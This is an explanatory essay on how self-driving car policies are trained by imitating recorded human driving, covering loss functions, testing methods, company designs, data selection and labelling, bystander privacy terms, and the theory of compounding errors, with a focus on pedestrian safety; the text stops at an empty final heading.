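# Training self-driving cars on human driving data, and the trade-offs over pedestrian safety

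## How a car learns to drive from recorded human driving

A self-driving car has to turn sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. For decades, engineers wrote most of the decision-making as explicit rules. Many developers now record people driving and train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, until its output resembles what the drivers did. The result is a driving policy, a learned function that takes in sensor data and returns a planned path or a control command. Each recorded stretch of driving used as a training example is called a demonstration, and training a policy to reproduce demonstrations is called imitation learning.

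The method matters to people outside the car because driving near them takes so much judgement. A driver decides how early to slow for someone at the kerb, how much room to leave, and whether to yield (slow or stop so the other person can go first). Drivers make these decisions partly by traffic law and otherwise by custom, and a recording of ordinary driving contains both.

### One demonstration, from the road to the network

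When a driver brakes for a pedestrian at a crosswalk and then drives on, the car's cameras record the whole event. Some vehicles also use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar, which tracks speed. Engineers turn part of this log into a training example with an input and a target. The input is the sensor record up to a chosen moment, often a short window. For example, comma.ai's openpilot software, which adds driver assistance to ordinary cars, gives its policy two seconds of context at five frames per second, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*. The target is the path the car took over the next few seconds. Nobody has to label the right answer by hand, because the recorded driving provides it.

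The network then predicts a path of its own, and the training software measures how far the prediction lies from the record. Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Driver*, use a simple measure. They describe the car at each instant by its position on the ground and its heading, (x, y, θ), and add up the absolute differences:

L = |x_human − x_policy| + |y_human − y_policy| + |θ_human − θ_policy|

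Suppose the driver braked and travelled 12 metres in two seconds, while the network predicts 20 metres with the same lane position and heading. The loss at the two-second mark is 8. An algorithm calculates how much each number inside the network contributed to the error, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. Over a large set of recordings, the policy learns to predict braking in similar scenes. The formula has no term for the pedestrian, so the policy learns to brake for her from the driver's example.

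Predicting the driver's action from the recorded scene in this way, one moment at a time, is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Scheel and colleagues go a step further. They let the policy drive for a number of steps in a simulator made from the recordings and minimise the whole run of errors,

J = E[ Σ γ^t L_t ],

where L_t is the loss at step t, γ is a discount factor that sets how much later steps count, and E is the average over the recorded scenes and the policy's runs through them. A policy that strays early in a run then pays for the consequences later in the same run.

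A driver at a junction may turn left or go straight, and the camera image alone does not show which. The British developer Wayve therefore gave the network a route command along with the images, a method called conditional imitation learning. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) reports a system that the company trained on 30 hours of driving and tested over 35 kilometres on two urban routes that were not in the training data. Wayve also found that a model trained on the raw recordings learns to drive straight ahead at the average speed, because most driving is like that, so its engineers rebalanced the examples across manoeuvres.

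The objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. In the examples so far, it is the distance from the human path. In reinforcement learning, the objective is instead a total reward that training raises. The policy acts by trial and error, and a program scores the outcome with a numerical reward, which might increase with progress along the route and decrease with collisions. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents imitation and reinforcement as the two common ways to frame the learning problem. Developers can mix them in a single objective.

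Trial-and-error learning mostly takes place in simulation. Scheel and colleagues call it impractical to base the reward on live interventions by a human in the car, because the method needs many trials and they are risky. It has worked on a small scale, though. In Wayve's first demonstration, a car learned to follow a lane from scratch, with a safety driver's occasional interventions as the only training signal.

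### Testing the policy

Open-loop testing shows a policy recorded scenes that it did not train on and compares its plan with what the human did. A common score is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) acknowledges that such tests are inexpensive and reproducible, but treats their scores only as auxiliary indicators because the policy's actions never change what happens next. If a plan drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the next frame is still recorded from the human driver's position. The test therefore cannot show whether errors accumulate or whether the policy can recover from them.

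In closed-loop testing, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. Developers with rival designs agree that this test matters most. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), that open-loop performance might look amazing and still not translate into how the car drives. He showed a year-old failure in which a Tesla had passed perhaps too close to a pedestrian. Engineers had rebuilt the scene in a learned simulator and let a newer network drive it, and the car began to move aside much earlier, as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle. Tesla chose this one clip, but it illustrates how closed-loop testing can show what happens when the car acts differently, which replaying a recording cannot.

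The boundary between open-loop and closed-loop is not quite fixed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, in which the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. By that standard, the simulator of Scheel and colleagues is only half closed, because the car's own errors build up but the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The difference is large for pedestrians, because a real person who notices that a car is not slowing may stop or step back, while a replayed one keeps walking.

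### Three designs

The oldest design still in use combines learned perception with hand-written planning. Neural networks detect vehicles, people, lane markings and signals, and a planner then searches for the path with the lowest total penalty. Engineers write the cost function that sets the penalties for coming close to an object, braking harshly or leaving the lane. Scheel and colleagues credit this approach with interpretability and functional guarantees, which matter for safety, but say it scales poorly as situations become more complex and rare events accumulate. Elluswamy gave the example of a puddle on a two-way road. A sensible driver who can see that the way is clear goes around it in the oncoming lane, but an engineer would have to set penalties for driving through water and for entering the oncoming lane that also work on every other road.

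A middle design keeps the perception stage but replaces the hand-written planner with a learned one, which takes a simplified map of the scene as input. In *Urban Driver*, this input combines lanes, stop signs and pedestrian crossings from a detailed map with the traffic lights and road users detected by the perception system. The input describes each pedestrian by position, heading, type and a few other attributes. Scheel and colleagues trained such a planner on 100 hours of recorded driving from Palo Alto, California, and ran it both in simulation and on real cars. The compact input makes training on long recordings practical. It also limits what the planner can learn, because details such as a glance towards the car or a hand on a pushchair are missing unless somebody chose to encode them. Elluswamy makes the same criticism of the interface between perception and planning in general, calling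 it lossy.

An end-to-end model removes that interface. A single trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or control command without hand-written stages, so training can use errors in the final path to adjust every part of the network, including the layers that process images. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's network can also predict objects, traffic lights and road boundaries on request, which helps engineers find out why it went wrong, although the car acts only on the control outputs. The drawback of this design is that no line of code specifies how the car treats a pedestrian, so engineers have to test the car to find out.

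### What developers describe in 2025 and 2026

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from comma.ai, states that most self-driving systems still rely on hand-coded perception outputs and engineered driving rules. The developers that publish most about learned driving describe a different approach.

In the purest version, which Tesla describes, a single large network takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, with no explicit perception stage. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page does not quite fit this description, since it mentions 48 networks in a full build and a planning and decision-making system, but the text may be old. Wayve describes the same basic design. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with the summary "sensor inputs,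 motion output, gigantic neural net in the middle". He added that the architecture must also be safe by design, because more data alone will not remove a network's errors.

comma.ai now trains its driving policy on human recordings indirectly. It first trains a world model on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. This network predicts the next video frames from the current ones and a steering or acceleration action. The driving policy then trains inside the simulated world and learns to match the actions that the world model outputs. The policy can still pick up human habits, because the world model learned from people which actions normally come next.

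Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, places its system between the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which training corrections flow from end to end, as in Tesla's, but which also produces explicit objects and road elements as intermediate outputs. A vision-language model, a general model trained on images and text, helps interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws and can overrule it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* took the 2025 disclosure as evidence that the companies' systems are converging. That is true of the training method, but the checking layer remains a real difference.

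The companies disagree about whether a separate layer is needed. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot hit refresh. Kendall thinks that attempts to join a rules-based system to a learned one often get the worst of both, or just add cost and complexity. Both men are defending the product they sell, and Waymo's post contains no side-by-side test of the designs. A separate layer lets engineers protect pedestrians by setting a limit that the recorded drivers did not obey.

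Responsibility for the driving depends on whether a human must supervise, not on which of these designs the car uses. In driver assistance, a human must supervise and stays responsible. Tesla tells owners on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page that they are responsible for speed and control at all times, whether or not the system is on. In driverless operation, no human in the car is driving. Waymo argues that a driver-assistance product cannot become driverless through gradual improvement alone, because human supervisors handle situations that the system would otherwise have to resolve itself. Tesla is attempting roughly that transition, and offers both supervised driving to its customers and a robotaxi service.

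### History

Learning to drive by copying is older than the current self-driving industry. In 1989 ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a vehicle after training on examples of the right steering response. Scheel and colleagues cite the 1989 work as an early use of behaviour cloning, on rural roads. In 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA trained a larger network to map camera images directly to steering. NVIDIA did not program object detection, mapping or path planning into the car. A company statement quoted by Teslarati said the car learned "simply by observing human drivers". City traffic, with its signals and pedestrians, came later. Wayve dates its first demonstration of end-to-end driving with control of both steering and speed to February 2019.

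After 2020, companies brought the method to products with large fleets. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, was already describing how the company moved functions one at a time from hand-written code into neural networks, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020). In 2021 comma.ai began to ship models it had trained end to end. Tesla switched to end-to-end driving on city streets in early 2024. According to a message on its cars' screens, reproduced by MarkLines, one network trained on millions of video clips had replaced 300,000 lines of code. Highway driving followed at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). By early 2026 Wayve claimed to have driven in more than 500 cities without tuning its model to any of them, in a funding announcement published by its investor Ontario Teachers'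 Pension Plan.

### Skill and habit

Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars face "mini-trolley problems" all the time, and that a machine trained on records of human driving picks up values "aligned with what humans value". This is plausible as a description of skill, since people brake smoothly and read one another's intentions in ways that engineers have struggled to write down. But people also speed, roll through stop signs and yield to some pedestrians more readily than to others, and what a driver does on one trip is weak evidence of what they would defend as right.

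Developers can keep some of the recorded drivers' habits and discard others. Waymo says that it once relied heavily on recordings of good manual driving and that its driverless miles now far exceed them. A separate evaluation model, the Critic, flags poor behaviour in those miles, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the next round of training. Waymo tunes the Critic for safety, compliance with traffic law, progress and comfort, which can conflict when someone is waiting at a crosswalk. Someone has to decide which habits to keep, and engineers make part of that decision each time they choose a recording, set an objective or write a rule around the network.

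## Whose driving is recorded and how it is selected

A developer has to decide whose driving to copy. It can pay people to drive its own cars, collect recordings from customers, download a public dataset, or learn from other road users filmed by its cameras. It then decides which recordings to keep and discards much of what it has. Both decisions affect how the trained policy drives near a person at the kerb, because imitation can only reproduce the drivers and moments left in the data.

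### The drivers

In Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied how a driving model improves with more data and computing power. They used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles, by the paid safety drivers who sit behind the wheel of Waymo's test cars. They excluded every mile that the software had driven wholly or partly by itself. The average speed works out to about 12 miles an hour, which suggests mostly city streets. An earlier Waymo system, *ChauffeurNet* (2018), learned from about 60 days of continuous driving, or roughly 1,440 hours.

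This corpus of 5.6 million miles is separate from the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven with no human at the wheel. Those driverless miles record the policy's own behaviour, so a policy trained on them, with the Critic's corrections, learns from an improved version of itself. The corpus belongs to a single research study, and Waymo's commercial system may learn from a different amount.

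A company that pays its drivers can tell them to keep to the speed limit and to stop for anyone waiting at a crosswalk, but paid driving is slow to accumulate. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), which draws on early work at Wayve, describes recordings that several drivers made over six months in a dense European-style city. The researchers trained on 30 hours of these recordings, the same amount as Wayve's 2019 system used. Baniodeh and colleagues say that in 2023 Wayve researchers trained a world model on 4,700 hours of driving.

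NVIDIA discloses the size of its driving dataset but less about the drivers. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. The model card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports roughly 115,000 hours and lists the sensors, but does not identify the drivers or describe the instructions they were given. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to hazards, notes that NVIDIA named the public datasets used for the previous version, Alpamayo 1.5, but that no comparable information is public for Alpamayo 2.

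Customers drive far more than any paid workforce, but they weren't hired for their driving. *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, by the newsletter writer codecompass00, puts Tesla's fleet at more than five million cars. Tesla's training data includes millions of video clips, but outsiders can't convert these into hours or miles without knowing how long the clips are. Fleet mileage doesn't show how much driving is in the training data either, because Tesla logs manual driving and driving under its own software through the same telemetry, and uses only a small part of either for training.

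comma.ai's software runs in cars that its users already own. In 2025 Goff and colleagues trained on up to 400,000 one-minute segments, about 6,700 hours. The 2.5 million minutes in the later openpilot release come to nearly 42,000 hours. The company's early public dataset, which *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks* (2018) used, held 7.5 hours of highway driving, where a policy would meet hardly any pedestrians.

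Public datasets are much smaller than the companies' own. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains 104,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, drawn from 570 hours of driving, according to *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022). Academic groups rely heavily on a few of these datasets. Four of the models in *ReactBench-AD* were trained on NAVSIM, a benchmark derived from the nuPlan recordings, so any habit of the nuPlan drivers could reappear in all four.

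NVIDIA's open collection is larger, with 1,727 hours of driving in 310,895 clips as of May 2026, according to the company's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026). The same page also lists the dataset at 80,000 hours. At 20 seconds each, the clips add up to the smaller figure, so the larger one appears to describe NVIDIA's internal corpus.

### Learning from strangers

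A car's sensors also record everyone around it, and their movements can serve as demonstrations too. *Learning by Watching*, by Zhang and Ohn-Bar, describes a way to use other vehicles like this. The software shifts and rotates an overhead map of the scene to another vehicle's position, which approximates what that vehicle's driver could see. It estimates the vehicle's speed and its route through the junction, and treats the path the vehicle took next as the correct answer.

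The weak point is whatever the other driver saw and the recording car did not. A van may hide a pedestrian from the recording car while the observed driver sees her and brakes. In the data, this looks like braking for no reason. Zhang and Ohn-Bar handle unexplained paths by mixing the observed path with one that a baseline model predicts:

target = β × observed path + (1 − β) × predicted path,

where β, between 0 and 1, expresses how far they trust the observation. They also mark the areas that the recording car could not see, so that the policy can take the gap into account. In their worked example, the correction turns unexplained braking into moving forward towards a red light. That is sensible if the braking was a measurement error. If the driver was braking for someone out of view, the correction removes part of the very behaviour that protected her.

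To measure how useful such data is, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on the Waymo car's own driving. They found that ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own. They caution that Waymo's cars collected all the data, so the observed traffic resembles the test conditions more than data from elsewhere would.

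Researchers disagree about whether a self-driving car should copy the drivers around it at all. Zhang and Ohn-Bar describe the people driving the surrounding vehicles as "expert drivers". In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning*, however, the scoring module, which judges candidate plans, learned only from the Waymo car's track in each scene, because those tracks do not contain "aggressive and unsafe behaviors". The other vehicles' tracks trained only the part of the system that predicts traffic. This separation seems sound, because the system needs to predict when other drivers will speed but does not need to imitate them.

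In this literature, "expert" usually means whoever is being copied. *ChauffeurNet* describes its recordings as expert driving, and Goff and colleagues call theirs expert demonstrations. The word by itself does not imply that anyone rated the drivers, compared their speeds with the limit or counted how often they yielded. Rating drivers would require a standard, and the obvious standards conflict. For example, a passenger may give a high rating to a brisk driver who leaves a pedestrian waiting to cross.

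### From recordings to training examples

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training, according to Teslarati. codecompass00 describes a selection process that begins in the car, where small trigger classifiers score what the cameras see. When a score passes a preset threshold, the car uploads the clip, and a human team reviews and labels it for the next round of training. This account is second-hand, but it shows that engineers choose what to build a trigger for and how high to set the threshold. A scene with no trigger, such as a driver rolling past someone who has stepped back onto the kerb, may never leave the car.

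Tesla does look for some dangers to pedestrians. Notebookcheck lists a child crossing at speed among the rare scenarios in Tesla's training. Common faults may get less attention. The Next Web (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation in which at least five people with access to Tesla's driving data said they routinely saw clips of cars exceeding the speed limit under Tesla's software. According to this account, engineers and managers treated the speeding as a low priority and gave more attention to unusual road layouts and rare lighting. The clips show the software driving, so they don't measure how often people speed in the human driving data, but the account is evidence of which faults the company thought worth correcting. A search for rare events is unlikely to select speeding because it is so common, even though a pedestrian's chance of surviving a collision depends heavily on speed.

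Developers clean the driving data after it is uploaded, and their choices about what to keep can affect pedestrian safety. Baniodeh and colleagues filtered and deduplicated their samples to make them "valid, interesting and diverse". Those criteria don't include lawfulness, though Waymo may have secured some of it by instructing its drivers. *ChauffeurNet* dropped segments in which the car stood still for a long time, and also highway driving, because the system could not see far enough ahead for it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a learned simulator built from 16,600 hours of driving, thins out repetitive clips such as straight highway driving and discards sequences in which automatic labels are highly uncertain. If partly hidden people are harder to label, discarding uncertain sequences could remove some of the encounters that matter most to their safety.

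The clearest case is *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), another driving simulator. Its filter removes clips with an average speed above 45 km/h and scenes with more than 20 labelled objects per frame, to avoid motion blur and confusion over hidden objects. This leaves few fast roads or crowded streets in the simulator's training data, so a policy trained in the simulator would get little experience of busy crossings. Anyone using such a simulator to test pedestrian safety would need to know about the filter.

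Developers then change how often the policy trains on each kind of scene. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* sorted its examples into bins by steering angle, then by speed, and drew equally from every bin to keep straight driving from dominating. Suppose there are 50 bins, and a rare one for sharp turns at low speed holds 1,000 of a million frames. Random sampling would draw from that bin 0.1 percent of the time. Equal sampling would raise this to 2 percent, a twentyfold increase.

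Oversampling rare scenarios does help. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and others in which adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding random ones. Baniodeh and colleagues report that the same study used 4 million demonstrations from 23 kinds of scenario, totaling about 30,000 hours. But developers have to define what counts as a scenario. Bins based on steering and speed describe the car's motion and not its cause, so slowing for a pedestrian falls in the same bin as slowing for a speed bump. Where there are too few recordings, developers can generate examples. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese phone and car maker, adds dangerous situations and alternative paths that are rare in natural driving. The designers have to decide what a good driver would have done in each of them, because they have no recording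 of a driver handling it.

### Labels that explain the driver

Some models learn to give a reason for each manoeuvre as well as a path, so their training data needs labelled reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA first selects only clips that contain an explicit driving decision, such as stopping for a red light or moving over to clear an obstacle. A human or automatic labeller finds the moment of decision, notes the causes visible up to that moment, and picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list. The list includes "yield", defined as slowing or stopping to give priority to particular road users, including pedestrians. The labeller then combines the decision and its causes into a short explanation.

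In older datasets, explanations often mentioned things that had no bearing on the manoeuvre, or events that had not yet happened. To avoid this, NVIDIA has labellers record only the factors that directly influenced the driver's decision. An explanation would therefore include a woman at a crosswalk if the driver slows for her, but can omit her if the driver ignores her and carries on, because she did not influence the decision. None of the fifteen decisions on the list is a failure to yield. A clip of that failure might be labelled as holding a steady speed on a clear road, or the selection step might discard it for containing no decision. In either case, the labels would not show the model that the driver did anything wrong.

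NVIDIA corrects some of this later, when reinforcement learning penalises collisions. That stage takes a lot of compute, so the company runs it on only part of the corpus. It selects scenes where the model assigns high probability to paths that the reward scores poorly, or low probability to paths that it scores well, and adds a similar share of random scenes. Scenes where the model and the reward agree are less likely to be selected, including those where neither rates a path poorly for passing close to someone.

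### Takeovers as corrections

When a person supervising a self-driving car takes over, the recording shows what the driving policy planned and how the person responded. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 of these recordings from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars automatically saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. The people at the wheel were ordinary drivers or safety testers.

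Most of the takeovers had little to do with danger to pedestrians. Navigation accounted for 35.8 percent of them, lane changes for 33.5 percent, and avoiding obstacles for 22.3 percent. In one of the obstacle cases, the car left too little room for a sanitation worker who had entered its path.

Drivers often intervene too late or without need, so Ren and colleagues do not simply copy what the human did next. They generate alternatives by starting the human's correction earlier, in steps of half a second, and by varying the model's own plans. A second network scores the alternatives. In training, they replace the recorded path with the best alternative only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score is higher by a set margin. In the sanitation worker example, the car moves aside sooner on the new target path.

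The scoring network learns what drivers want partly from takeovers. Ren and colleagues treat any path that leads to a takeover within six seconds as undesirable. This is reasonable when the driver saw a hazard, but a driver may also press the accelerator because the car is waiting for somebody slow to cross, and waiting is then treated as undesirable. Keeping the model's own plans among the alternatives offers some protection, as does the required margin. But neither identifies which takeovers came from impatience and should be disregarded, and pedestrians have no way to register an objection of their own.

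### The people in the recordings

Employees record as part of their job, and customers can read the terms before using the car, though few do. Pedestrians have not agreed to be recorded and usually cannot tell which passing cars are saving footage. Because triggers and takeovers select unusual moments, a person a car nearly hits is more likely to end up in a dataset than someone it passes without incident. In the process codecompass00 describes, people then watch the clip.

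The licence for *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, part of NVIDIA's open collection, includes some protections for the people filmed. NVIDIA states that it has made reasonable efforts to anonymise the data. Users may not try to identify anyone, process faces or gait to recognise people, or track licence plates. They also may not use the data for unethical surveillance or to help authorities enforce traffic law. Users must cooperate if a person exercises legal rights over the data, though a bystander would first have to discover that she was recorded. They must also delete their copies when NVIDIA tells them to. These terms apply to people who download the data, not to NVIDIA's handling of its own, much larger corpus.

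One of the protections bars users from labeling the race, ethnicity, gender, age or health of anyone in the recordings. This guards against profiling, but it also stops researchers from using the data to check whether the recorded drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians or to old people, a habit that a car trained to imitate them could learn. Elsewhere in the same agreement, NVIDIA encourages users to address unintended bias without saying how they might detect it under this restriction. Letting an approved auditor work with the labels and publish only totals would serve both aims better than a flat ban.

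The agreement also treats benchmarking results and performance data relating to the dataset as confidential. If this clause is read literally, researchers might need NVIDIA's permission to publish a finding about how the recorded drivers behave. The company may not apply it so strictly, since it promotes the data for research.

### Who controls the data

Zhang and Ohn-Bar objected that driving data was "in the hands of a few isolated organizations", which shared small portions for research and kept the bulk private because of its value. They were partly concerned about safety, because each company encounters only some of the rare events on the road, and a missing example could lead to a crash instead of a safe manoeuvre. When companies do not share their data, each also has to rediscover dangers that another has already recorded.

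NVIDIA has responded by publishing models and data. When it announced Alpamayo 2 Super, it argued that open models and datasets strengthen competition, give developers greater control and make deployment more transparent. The model's licence allows commercial use and adaptation, which is a substantial concession. But the 1,727 hours of open recordings equal only about 1.5 percent of the 115,000 hours used to train the model, and NVIDIA says its end-to-end driving model needs tens of thousands of hours. A newcomer can adapt the finished model but could not build its equal from the open recordings, or find out from them what the model learned from the other 98 percent.

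Access also comes with conditions. The NCore licence limits use to developing vehicles with NVIDIA technology and expires after twelve months. NVIDIA's *CASCADE*, which adds detailed annotations of cause and effect to more than 2,000 clips, is available only to users the company approves individually, and only for non-commercial research. These restrictions can protect the people in the footage, but they also let the company decide who can examine its data.

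The published figures cited here cover hours, miles, clips, cities and sensors. They do not include the share of demonstrations in which the driver was speeding, how often drivers yielded to somebody waiting at a crosswalk, or how many such clips the filters removed. A company with lane maps, speed limits and tracked pedestrians in its logs could calculate all three, at least roughly, and publish the totals without releasing any video.

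## What copying drivers does and does not optimise

Once a developer has chosen the recordings, the imitation loss determines what a policy learns from them. *Urban Driver* added up the absolute differences between the human path and the policy's path. Another standard version squares the distance, so that large errors weigh disproportionately more:

L = Σ_t ‖p_human(t) − p_policy(t)‖²

where p(t) is the car's position on the ground at moment t of the plan. A policy can also give a probability to each action open to it. Training then raises the probability of whatever the driver did, by minimising

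L = − Σ_i log π(a_i | o_i)

where o_i is the scene in example i, a_i is the driver's action, and π(a_i | o_i) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. An action that the policy rated 90 percent likely adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it rated 10 percent likely adds 2.30. The two losses are closely related. If the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around a single predicted path, minimising one is the same as minimising the other.

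Neither formula has a term for harm, and the theory of imitation does not require the driver to have driven well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines success as coming close to the expert's performance, and stresses that the expert can be any policy, not necessarily a good one. A perfect copy of a careless driver would therefore meet this definition.

### Stopping short and stopping past

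Suppose a human driver stops one metre from a pedestrian on a crosswalk. A plan that stops a metre earlier leaves two metres of room, while one that stops a metre later reaches the pedestrian. Both plans end one metre from the driver's stopping point, so both add 1 to the squared loss. A plan that falls two metres behind the human driver's position on an empty road adds 4, although it endangers nobody.

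Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, make the same criticism using the example of an emergency stop. A plan that goes further than the human driver did may hit the vehicle in front, while one that falls short is usually safe, but the loss penalises both equally. They add that a small sideways error while overtaking can take the car out of its lane and into a collision, yet adds very little to the loss.

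Dangerous plans close to the human path are easy to find. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched a library of about 16,000 candidate paths for those that averaged between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human path in each training scene, then scored them automatically with the NAVSIM benchmark. In 85.8 percent of the training samples, at least one of these paths scored zero. A path can score zero for leaving the road as well as for hitting someone, and the surrounding traffic only replayed its recorded movements, so the figure is not a collision rate. It does show that in most ordinary scenes a plan can have a low imitation loss and still fail seriously.

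### Errors that build up

A policy that matches the recordings almost perfectly can still drive badly, because its small errors carry it into positions that no demonstration covers. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane leaves no record of how to get back from the kerb. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the resulting damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

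J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a drive with T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy π chooses a different action from the expert π*, measured in situations the expert encountered.

The square comes from multiplying two factors of T. The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, so the probability of a mistake somewhere is roughly Tε. After that mistake, it may be in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive and incur the full cost at up to T further decisions. With an invented error rate of one in 10,000 and ten decisions a second, the bound on the extra cost is 1 for a ten-second drive and 36 for a one-minute drive, which is six times as long. Ross and Bagnell constructed a worst-case problem in which the cost grows this way, but it grows more slowly on many drives.

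Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a first policy on demonstrations and lets it drive. The expert then states what he would have done in each situation the policy reached, and the developer adds these answers to the data, retrains on all of it and repeats. The policy therefore learns from the situations that its own mistakes produce. Apart from a constant, the bound on the extra cost becomes uTε, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive. The error rate ε is now measured in situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on.

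The size of u matters a great deal for pedestrians. It is small when the car drifts towards the kerb, because a good driver can steer back within a second or two, but large when the policy fails to brake for someone a few metres ahead, because no expert can undo that mistake. In the worst case u is as large as T, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over plain copying then disappears.

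The method also needs an expert who can respond in the situations the policy gets into, and some of those are too dangerous for a human driver. Human takeovers on the road provide some of these responses. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program as the expert. They let an adapted version of openpilot drive through computer reconstructions of real streets, and whenever the car strayed, a program with access to the map calculated a path back. A version trained only on human recordings scored zero in 91 of 433 test scenes because it crashed, left the road or strayed from the route. Training with the corrections reduced that number to about 35. Gao and colleagues also used these scenes to choose their settings, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

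The corrections dealt with steering, and none of the training targets slowed the car down. A layer of rules still limited speed based on the model's estimate of the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed that limit, the number of zero scores rose to 103. The experiment is good evidence that interactive correction fixes drifting, but it provides little evidence about braking for pedestrians.

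Gao and colleagues also compared open-loop and closed-loop scores. In open-loop testing on NAVSIM, their policy scored 88.5 out of 100, and DrivoR, a planner they used for comparison, scored 93.7. In closed-loop testing on the reconstructed streets, their policy scored 0.91 out of 1 and DrivoR scored 0.35. DrivoR had no training in that simulator, which accounts for some of the gap.

Later theory includes results both more and less optimistic than the original bound. Foster and colleagues show that with the log-likelihood loss, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of candidate policies includes the expert's and is not too complex. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) object that such results depend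 on matching the expert's action exactly, which is feasible for a chess move or a word but not for a steering angle. They prove that for continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and the system naturally damps disturbances.

The exponential result has exceptions, several of which apply to modern driving systems. Simchowitz and colleagues find that errors accumulate less when a policy carries out actions in blocks, or when it is a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise. Demonstrations that are spread widely enough also help, so a fleet of drivers who wander a little and correct themselves may teach recovery better than one flawless driver. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous controls and found that error did not grow with the length of the task. A driving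 policy's errors could therefore grow exponentially, but they won't necessarily do so.

### Crashes missing from the record

Recorded drivers hardly ever hit anyone. Shang and colleagues report that the human drivers in NAVSIM score 100 out of 100 on avoiding at-fault collisions. Two camera-based models trained by imitation, VADv2 and UniAD, score just under 98. A small network that receives only the car's own state, and so cannot detect other road users, still scores 93.0, though it drives poorly in other ways and often leaves the drivable area. A policy can therefore get most of the collision score without detecting pedestrians, and only a few points are left to separate a policy that responds to pedestrians from one that does not.

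Adding recordings of crashes would not solve this, because the imitation loss cannot mark an example as bad and the model would learn to copy the crash. Waymo's researchers encountered the shortage with *ChauffeurNet*, where 30 million examples were not enough for plain behaviour cloning to handle complex situations. They responded by adding artificial disturbances to the recorded driving and separate losses that penalised undesirable events.

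Training on more ordinary driving can make a policy worse. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues trained policies in a simulated town and tested them among cars and pedestrians. Beyond a certain amount of data, adding more helped less and sometimes worsened performance in unfamiliar conditions, because common manoeuvres accumulated faster than rare ones. The policies copied a program that always obeyed the traffic rules and never crashed, so better-behaved drivers would not have prevented the decline, which came from the method and the mix of scenes.

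### Correlations mistaken for causes

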